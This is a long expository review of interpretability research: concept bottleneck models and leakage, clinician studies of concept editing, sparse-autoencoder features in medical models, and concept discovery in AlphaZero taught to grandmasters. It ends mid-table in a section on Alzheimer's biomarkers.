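Developers can avoid searching a finished network for concepts by building the concepts in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for knee X-rays. One part of their model, *g*, takes an X-ray *x* and predicts ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. Another part, *f*, predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers alone:

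*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

A radiologist can read the predicted concepts *ĉ*, replace one she thinks is wrong and see the new grade *ŷ*. To take invented numbers, suppose *f* uses only two signs:

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs

The model predicts 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, which gives a grade of 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.8. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. If she thinks the spur is real, she can still make the change to find out how much the grade depends on it. Unlike a TCAV score, this edit is an intervention on the model's internal values.

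The bottleneck did not make the knee model less accurate. Its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. On a task with 200 bird species, however, bottleneck models misidentified 20% to 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. Developers also need training data with every concept labelled.

Koh and colleagues also tried to predict the ten knee signs from the standard network's activations. The average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for a bottleneck model. The standard network graded knees about as well but represented the radiologists' signs less clearly, which suggests that it relied partly on information other than those signs.

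In the paper's correction experiment, the researchers simulated a clinician by replacing the model's predictions with values that radiologists had already recorded. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation assumes that an expert notices the error, knows the right value and takes the time to enter it. Radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade, so the recorded values contain much of the answer.

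Later studies have continued to simulate the expert's corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced wrong concept predictions in cancer imaging models with the true labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' scores for separating the diagnoses rose by only 0.011 for breast masses but by 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper's recommendations for future work include tests in which radiologists choose what to correct.

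Correcting a model's concepts can make its answers worse, even when every correction is right. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that judges how brain tumours respond to treatment. Correcting the most influential concepts first improved its answers, but correcting more than two concepts in random order made them worse than correcting none. The concepts depend on one another, so if a doctor corrects a tumour's current size but leaves the old percentage change in place, the model receives two numbers that contradict each other. An interface could recalculate the related values, although this is easier for measurements than for signs that tend to occur together.

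### When a concept carries other information

A correction is also hard to interpret if the number labelled "bone spurs" also carries other information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this problem, called leakage, with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of digits, then trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was ever true, so neither could help decide whether a digit was odd or even. But a second network given only the two predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

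The information was in the exact probabilities. A digit shaped a little like a 4 might get 0.03 and another 0.001. A person would read both as "not a 4", but the second network could use the difference.

Suppose a knee model gives healthy joints a spur value of 0.1 at one hospital and 0.2 at another that treats more severe cases. The second part of the model can learn to assign a higher grade when the value is 0.2. A radiologist who reads both values as "no spur" won't notice the difference. If she enters 0 to confirm that there is no spur, she also removes the information about the hospital, and the grade changes even though she agreed with the model.

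Some obvious remedies did not work. Training the concept predictor before the rest of the model, so that it could not adapt to the final task, did not prevent leakage in the digit experiment. Mahinpei and colleagues also added unnamed slots to hold whatever the named concepts left out, but the named concepts still carried other information. Training the concepts to be uncorrelated did not prevent this either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

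A stricter remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), such a model by definition cannot leak if its developers train the two parts separately. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could capture a lot about the digits. A yes/no rule removes the difference between 0.03 and 0.001, but a pattern of many answers can still carry information that none of the concepts describes.

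Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to keep some of this uncertainty by running the concept predictor repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaging the yes/no answers. On artificial data with uninformative concepts, this correctly brought accuracy back to about 50%. More flexible designs may make leakage worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this criticism of concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one.

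Other work tries to detect leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares how much the predicted concepts reveal about the answer with how much the true concepts reveal. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) applies a similar test to the concepts that should matter least. If their predicted values predict the answer better than their true values do, they must contain extra information. In its example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Such tests are necessary because leakage doesn't always make a model less accurate, so ordinary validation can miss it.

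Removing leakage can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another artificial task, the answer depended on three concepts, but only two of them were named in the model. The model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a network that received the true values of the two named concepts. The extra accuracy came from leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues in favor of leakage. A hospital that wants only accuracy might reasonably accept leakage, but then it shouldn't present the named concepts as the full reason for a diagnosis.

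### When people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let clinicians correct a model's concept predictions. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its predictions for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each prediction with a slider. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps. The model was right on 70% of the images.

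Seven of the twelve clinicians made a total of 93 changes to the concept values, and only 14 changed the model's answer. The clinicians who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but the model's answers did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different concepts from the ones clinicians adjusted.

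The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images where they changed a concept and 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that making changes helped the clinicians trust the model only as much as was warranted. But the clinicians may have used the sliders when they already doubted the answer. Every participant had the concepts and sliders, so the study also can't show whether either helped more than seeing the model's answer alone.

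*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparisons, but its 705 participants came from an online recruitment site and were not selected as experts. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Another identified two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the AI was wrong on two.

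| What participants had | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and six concepts they could edit | 83% | 83% |

Participants who saw the concepts were two to four points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The most encouraging result was that fixed concepts reduced overreliance on the AI when it misjudged an email, from 45% among participants who saw only its answer to 32%. This difference was only just significant, and there was no significant difference of this kind for the sparrows.

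About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the sparrow group's accuracy was 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. But people who choose to edit may already be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so carefulness is unlikely to explain all the gain. They think editing helps most when the task is difficult and the concepts are easy to see. Editing may also reveal a model's weaknesses, since people who edited concepts were less inclined than the answer-only group to think the system would outperform a novice.

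Editing has worked better for recommending documents. Furby and colleagues cite a system in which users' changes to the concepts made the recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate. A dermatologist can be wrong about a mole, but users of such a system are the best judges of what they want to read.

The number of concepts in an explanation also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to find concepts in photographs and guess which of four answers a model would give. With eight concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and took about 17 seconds per picture. With 32, they found 56.8% and took about 46 seconds. Their guesses about the model were about as accurate with eight concepts (64.8% correct) as with 32 (63.6%). People who saw only example pictures guessed 60.0% correctly. Most participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts to 4 or 64, and the researchers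 recommend using no more than 32. Radiologists would presumably recognise signs on an X-ray more reliably, but they would still need time to check each one.

The concepts need checking because models often get them wrong. When readers checked each concept prediction in the chest X-ray study in *RadPRISM* (2026), they judged 98% of pacemaker predictions correct on one set of images, but only 77% of feeding tube predictions. *ReCAP* (2026) shows that a correct diagnosis can come with an unreliable concept explanation. Its proposed method collects concepts one at a time and allows for errors in predicting them, which made explanations shorter and more reliable without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

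Most other clinical studies have asked experts to rate concept-based explanations. In the largest that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans useful in 72.4% of cases. Many are much smaller. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) had one radiologist grade a model's reasoning on 20 breast imaging cases. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) had three dermatologists fill in questionnaires about six reports, which they found consistent with their own intuition. The gastroenterologists had said the same of the TCAV scores, even though those scores missed the instruments.

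## Features found inside medical models, and what clinicians make of them

TCAV and concept bottleneck models cover only the concepts that somebody thought to include. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of features, which people or other AI models name afterwards. It could therefore reveal that a medical model responds to something nobody would have thought to test, such as one hospital's note template.

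Researchers seem to have shown such features to domain experts more often in medicine than in any other field, but even there they rarely do so. Most studies have used language models to judge whether the features make sense.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation usually has no clear meaning. The most common hypothesis for why, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than the activation has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these concepts.

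Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use one of the simplest designs. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, which contains the strength of every feature in the dictionary:

*z* = max(0, *W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

Training sets the table of weights *W* and the lists *b* and *c*. Replacing negative values with zero means that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

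*x̂* = *b* + *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Training looks for the values that make this loss as small as possible:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which favours descriptions that use few features, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

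Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features: "enlarged heart" with direction (1, 0), "pacemaker" with direction (0, 1) and "fluid" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let *b* be zero and *λ* be 0.1.

| Strengths | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Enlarged heart 3, pacemaker 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
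| Fluid 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fluid 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The penalty makes "fluid" alone a better description than "enlarged heart" plus "pacemaker", although both rebuild the activation perfectly. It also makes 4.95 slightly better than the exact value of 5, a side effect called shrinkage. Many newer SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a set number of the strongest features.

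### From activation to label

An SAE gives each feature a number, not a name. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, describe how they named the features in SAE-Rad, a system that writes radiology reports. It starts from an image model that summarises a chest X-ray in 768 numbers. Their SAE has 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on a typical X-ray. To name a feature, they:

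1. found the ten X-rays on which it was strongest;
2. collected the reports that radiologists had written about those X-rays;
3. asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, what the reports had in common.

The paper prints Claude's full answer for one feature. According to Claude's notes, eight of the ten reports described an enlarged heart (though Claude then counted seven), and five of those eight also described an abnormal aorta. The other two reports mentioned neither. Claude labelled the feature as an enlarged heart with abnormalities of the aorta, particularly twisting and calcification.

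Only half of the reports support the whole label. The instructions probably contributed to this, because Claude had to give a single explanation, as precise as possible, joining elements with "and" and avoiding "or". Claude also saw only the reports, not the X-rays. An enlarged heart and a calcified aorta both become more common with age, so the feature might respond to signs of old age that the radiologists had no reason to mention. A clinician who saw only the label would not know this.

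### Checking the labels automatically

Researchers usually test a feature's label by giving it to a language model with new examples and asking the model to predict which examples activate the feature. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) did this in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* for MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o labelled nearly all of the 16,384 features, using 50 examples for each, and the researchers scored each label on up to 200 other examples.

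Only 288 features (1.8%) had labels with an F1 score above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, which the researchers treat as no better than guessing. Labels tended to be too broad. High-scoring labels included the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96), but also the use of the word "however" in a report (0.93). A low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless, because GPT-4o worked from text alone and could not have recognised a purely visual pattern. The researchers used only text because they doubted it could read X-rays.

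Renzulli and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, using a dictionary of 8,192 features. They gave the images to a medical model, MedGemma, to label the features. They found 21 distinct labels that let MedGemma pick out the right X-rays more than 70% of the time, compared with two when they labelled the individual numbers in MedCLIP's activations. But because MedGemma both wrote and checked the labels, a wrong label could pass if MedGemma regularly mistakes one condition for another. The researchers say medical experts still need to check the features.

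A label can also pass the test without being medically useful. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variation in a language model's activations on medical text than general-purpose SAEs did. Their features included "infectious mononucleosis" and "femur in orthopedic injuries", while the example features from a general-purpose SAE included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

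All of these labels scored above 0.9, so the score is a poor guide to whether a doctor would care about the feature. One feature from the medical SAE, with a score of 0.97, responds to "lapse" and is active on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, which have little in common besides the word "prolapsed".

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found similar labelling mistakes in Llama 3.1, a general language model. A feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so it also activated on "coffin". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, activated on a camera's exposure setting. Other labels fit well, including one for regret and sadness. In clinical notes, "discharge" can mean leaving hospital or fluid from a wound, so a feature that responded to the word could easily be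 labelled with only one of these meanings.

### Whether the model uses the feature

A feature can be active without affecting the output, so researchers also adjust its strength and check whether the output changes. Results in medical models have been mixed.

Bouzid and colleagues added or subtracted a feature's direction in MAIRA-2's activations while the model wrote a report. They hoped this could eventually stop the model from inventing text, such as a note that somebody had phoned the physician. A language model judged whether the report changed as intended and whether anything else changed. The intervention worked as intended for some features, but for others it altered unrelated parts of the report or had no visible effect.

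Abdulaal and colleagues turned up a pacemaker feature, rebuilt the activation and used an image generator to produce the corresponding X-ray. A pacemaker appeared, and it disappeared when they turned the feature off. They did the same with a feature for an enlarged heart. This is good evidence that the features carry the information their labels describe. It doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on them, because the generator only produces images.

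Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a model that predicts the next event in a patient's health record. They changed features connected with warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, to see whether the model's predicted clotting tests would change. In three of four conditions, the effects were larger than those of random changes, but they were not statistically significant.

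### Five medical experts predict when a feature is active

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) seem to provide the most direct test of whether clinicians understand such labels, in *Explanations that Transfer*. They work at Doctolib, a French health technology company, and studied models that search medical literature for passages relevant to a question. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the passages and questions on which it was strongest. For example, the description of the feature labelled "bone" mentions bone tissue, regeneration and remodelling.

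Five clinicians who work with Doctolib read descriptions of 30 features, each with a passage of text, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. The feature was active on 15 of the 30 passages. The average of the five ratings was correct for 27 passages, and on the other three the feature was active but the experts thought it was not.

The experts' average ratings also had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a random positive case had a 92% chance of ranking above a random negative one.

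The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 that scored best in automated tests, out of a dictionary of thousands. The result therefore shows that clinicians can understand the best labels, but it doesn't show whether they would understand a typical one. The experts' predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. When a small language model did the same task on a wider selection of features, its average correlation was 0.44, and 0.23 to 0.33 on other collections of medical text. Some of that gap may be because doctors read medical text better than the model does.

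Averaging five people's ratings also cancels out some individual mistakes, but a doctor at work would usually read a label alone. With only 30 passages, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

The experts did not make any clinical decisions. Predicting that a "bone" feature will be active on a passage about bone grafts tests whether the label fits the feature, and a doctor could do it perfectly without getting any better at searching the literature.

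One of the paper's examples does suggest how the features might help her. A question asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids. The search model ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. It scores a passage by multiplying each feature's strength in the question by its strength in the passage, then adding up the results. For the acne passage, the four features the researchers highlighted were:

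| Feature | Strength in question | Strength in passage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.150 |
| Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.050 |
| Infant health | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A paediatrician could see that the acne passage scored nothing for infants and look further down the list. This search model ranks passages by the features themselves, so the arithmetic is exactly what it computes. But the four features account for only 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the correct passage's, so other features could explain most of the correct passage's low rank. Bouchacourt and Brison did not test whether doctors find better answers when they see the features.

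### What the features leave out

Most medical models do not work from SAE features, so an explanation based on them may miss part of what the model uses. Researchers measure how much is missing by comparing how well the features and the original activations support the same prediction.

Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowers the model's performance only slightly. In *Mammo-SAE* (2025), doing so in a mammography model lowered the AUC for detecting masses and suspicious calcifications by less than 2%.

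In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 909,873 CT and MRI images. For one image model, ten features achieved an AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.907 for the full activations. That is 87.8% of the full AUC, but roughly 73% of the improvement over guessing, which scores 0.5. The task was to recognise anatomy, and the dataset excluded scans with disease, so ten features may not be enough to find a tumour.

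The health-records study by Sainsbury and colleagues gives more reason for concern. They predicted patients' deaths from features, from the original activations and from a count of the entries in each record.

| Records used | Features | Original activations | Simple counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care), whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
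| eICU (intensive care), first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT (outpatients), first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

Doctors need a prediction before the end of a stay. After 48 hours, the features did worse than the original activations in both sets of intensive care records, and on MIMIC-IV they did worse even than counting entries. The outpatient result was similar but rests on only 41 deaths. The features did best when given the whole stay, but that comparison is misleading because records from the end of a stay contain events, such as orders for comfort care, that all but reveal the patient is dying.

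A hospital could therefore use a model that predicts from the features, which makes the explanation complete but may make the predictions less accurate. Or it could keep the original model and show doctors features that describe only part of what the model relies on.

### One model, many possible dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs from three random starts, and only 21% of the features recurred. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. They cite a recurrence rate of 30% for large language models.

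In a study by Sainsbury and colleagues, the feature that best predicted death responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, along with a high white cell count. A cardiologist would probably find this convincing, but the feature might not reappear if someone retrained the sparse autoencoder on the same medical model. The researchers advise treating individual features as illustrations.

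For example, an SAE with "fluid" in its dictionary would best describe the activation (3, 4) as fluid alone. An SAE from another training run that hadn't found that direction would describe the same activation as an enlarged heart and a pacemaker. A doctor would read these as two different patients, but both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so we can't tell from the reconstruction error which is right.

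Abdulaal and colleagues tried three dictionary sizes, and the middle one produced the most accurate reports. They suggest that features in a small dictionary are too coarse, while those in a very large one are too fine to be described in the language of radiologists' reports. A dictionary can also contain near-duplicate features. MAIRA-2 has two well-labelled features for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), so a researcher who suppressed one and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model ignores atelectasis.

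Hu and colleagues conclude that SAE features are not a unique description of a model. They also cite evidence that groups of features can be more stable than single features, because separately trained SAEs may cover the same region of the activations but divide it differently. If so, it may be safer to tell a doctor that a prediction depended on signs of heart damage in general than to name one feature. Researchers would still have to check that the broader statement holds across training runs.

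### Whether features change clinicians' decisions

There appears to be no published trial of whether showing clinicians features from inside a medical model changes their decisions, for better or worse.

SAE-Rad came closer to clinical work than most, because a radiologist reviewed its reports. The radiologist read 30 reports on ten X-rays without knowing which system had written each one, and corrected them sentence by sentence.

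| Source of the report | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Errors with significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 | 3 |
| CheXagent, another AI system | 62 | 52 | 8 |
| Report copied from the most similar X-ray | 44 | 35 | 5 |

SAE-Rad did best, but the radiologist still changed three quarters of its sentences, and the differences in serious errors are too small to mean much with one reader. The study also tested the reports rather than the features. Claude wrote each report from the feature labels, and was told that some of them might be wrong and that it could add deductions. In one report it suggested that fluid overload might be due to kidney disease. A radiologist can't assume that such a sentence describes anything the image model detected.

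Features might also help patients even when no clinician looks at the features. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) proposes CAST, a method for models that predict from intensive care discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such models can learn to rely on templates, separators and standard phrases, which may correlate with patients' outcomes at one hospital but not at another.

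CAST trains an SAE on the model's activations, and a language model labels each feature as clinically relevant or as an artefact of how staff write notes. CAST then subtracts the artefacts from each activation *h*:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* − (sum of *z*<sub>*j*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub> over the artefact features)

CAST removes only the artefact features and trains the later layers on what remains. Leaving the rest of the activation alone avoids much of the loss that comes from replacing activations with a reconstruction. Mu and Chen report that models trained this way predict better than the same models with ordinary training. In one real note, suppressing the artefacts corrected a false alarm.

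CAST also gives an auditor a list of the suppressed artefacts and a score for how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction. The score is the feature's strength multiplied by the kind of directional derivative that TCAV uses. On 30 notes, ranking the features by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing each one (a rank correlation of 0.976), so the score seems to be a good guide to what the model relied on.

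The labels are again the weak point, because a wrong label now changes the model as well as the explanation. Suppose a feature responds to a standard heading for palliative care, and the language model labels it as a template. Removing the feature would hide strong evidence that the patient is dying. A doctor who read through the suppressed features would probably notice the mistake, and that review may be a better use of her time than reading feature scores for every patient. Nobody seems to have tested how many such mistakes clinicians would catch.

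## Learning new domain knowledge from a model's internals

A clinician can check a feature's label only against what she already knows, but a model may also have learned something about medicine, biology or chess that no expert knows. Researchers can look for this knowledge in the model's internals, and an expert who learns it doesn't have to oversee the model or even use it again. The most direct test involved four chess grandmasters. Chess suits this research because programs have long been stronger than people and a player's improvement is fairly easy to measure.

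### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead through possible continuations. If the network had nothing in common with human chess, people would have little hope of learning from it.

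McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, began with concepts that chess players already know, such as passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), mobility and king safety. For each concept, they trained a simple model, called a probe, to predict the concept's value from the network's activations.

The probes could reconstruct many of these concepts from AlphaZero's activations, often more accurately than from the description of the board that the network receives. Early in training, AlphaZero's judgement of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later. The match with human concepts was usually incomplete, though, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can show only a correlation.

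Human concepts may also fit worst in the layers closest to the network's move output. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

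A probe can find only the concepts somebody thought to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for new ones. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other, so a disagreement might reflect something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

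In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction *v* in the activations, and that the preferred line has more of it at every step:

*v* · *p*<sub>*t*</sub> ≥ *v* · *q*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*t*</sub> and *q*<sub>*t*</sub> are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and of an inferior one. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one with the smallest |*v*<sub>1</sub>| + |*v*<sub>2</sub>| + …, which usually makes most of its entries zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours.

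Suppose an activation has three numbers:

| | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| After two moves | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

In this example, the preferred line must score at least 1 point more than the other line after each move, because without a minimum gap a vector of zeros would meet the requirement. Both (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give a gap of exactly 1 after each move. The method picks (0.5, 0, 0) because its entries have the smaller sum, 0.5 rather than 1. By this method, the plan is about whatever the first number measures.

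Most vectors this procedure finds are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One kept only the concepts that another AI could learn. To test this, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

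The other filter tested for novelty and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the filters would keep about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. To test a concept for novelty, the researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. They kept the concept if the activations from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. Passing this test does not show that a concept is absent from human chess.

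### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, then tried four new ones per concept. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

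| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player seems to cover all three phases, so each percentage is based on at most 16 puzzles.

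One grandmaster improved from solving none of the four puzzles on one concept to solving two. The concept roughly involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to get one's own pieces onto better squares. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

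Another puzzle for this concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". The researchers admit it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

The players' scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three, and fell on two. The preprint suggests that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people. With only four puzzles before and four after, scores on a concept could also fail to improve because the second set happened to be harder.

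Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the result is less precise than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, the standard error must be at least 0.3.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from realising that these puzzles tended to have strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and reply that players at this level always look for unusual ideas. That is reasonable, but one of the players had just missed 12 out of 12 puzzles. The researchers could have tested each player on some concepts the player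 had not studied. If scores had risen just as much on those, the particular concepts would not have mattered.

Players were scored on whether they matched AlphaZero's moves, which is not quite the same as playing well. One puzzle in the preprint has several viable moves, so a player could find a good one and still get no credit. A grandmaster who had only learned which moves AlphaZero tends to choose would score higher without being any stronger. A second chess engine could have graded the quality of each answer.

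### What the internal analysis added

The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, as chess players normally do. The vectors were used only to choose the positions, and the grandmasters never saw them. People had already learned from AlphaZero without access to its network, and the book *Game Changer* analysed the themes of its games in detail. So analysing AlphaZero's internals was worthwhile only if it produced more instructive examples than a simpler method would have.

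The experiments with AI students give some evidence that learning a concept helped. Students trained on positions illustrating a concept improved much more on new positions from that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random positions, so part of their advantage may have come from better training material in general rather than from a shared concept.

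A tougher comparison would use positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagree. Researchers can find these using only the program's moves, and they are probably harder and more surprising than random positions. If grandmasters learned as much from a random selection of these disagreements as from positions chosen using the vectors, the vectors would have added little.

The researchers tried to describe the concepts in familiar terms by measuring how each one relates to named concepts. The concept with the provoked pawn was related to gaining space and recapturing material. This helps a reader somewhat, but many chess plans gain space, so the description would not let a player find AlphaZero's move.

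### Findings from biological models

In biology and medicine, checking a pattern found inside a model often takes a laboratory experiment, because these fields have no equivalent of a chess engine to confirm that an answer is right.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is one of the more developed attempts to learn new domain knowledge from a model's internals. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a model built by Prima Mente that reads fragments of DNA found in blood. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using samples from 81 people. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation.

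The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. They then built a much simpler model from fragment lengths alone. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept the 11 of the resulting 2,478 measures that were most consistently useful. They tested the simple model on 25 people from another study.

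| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
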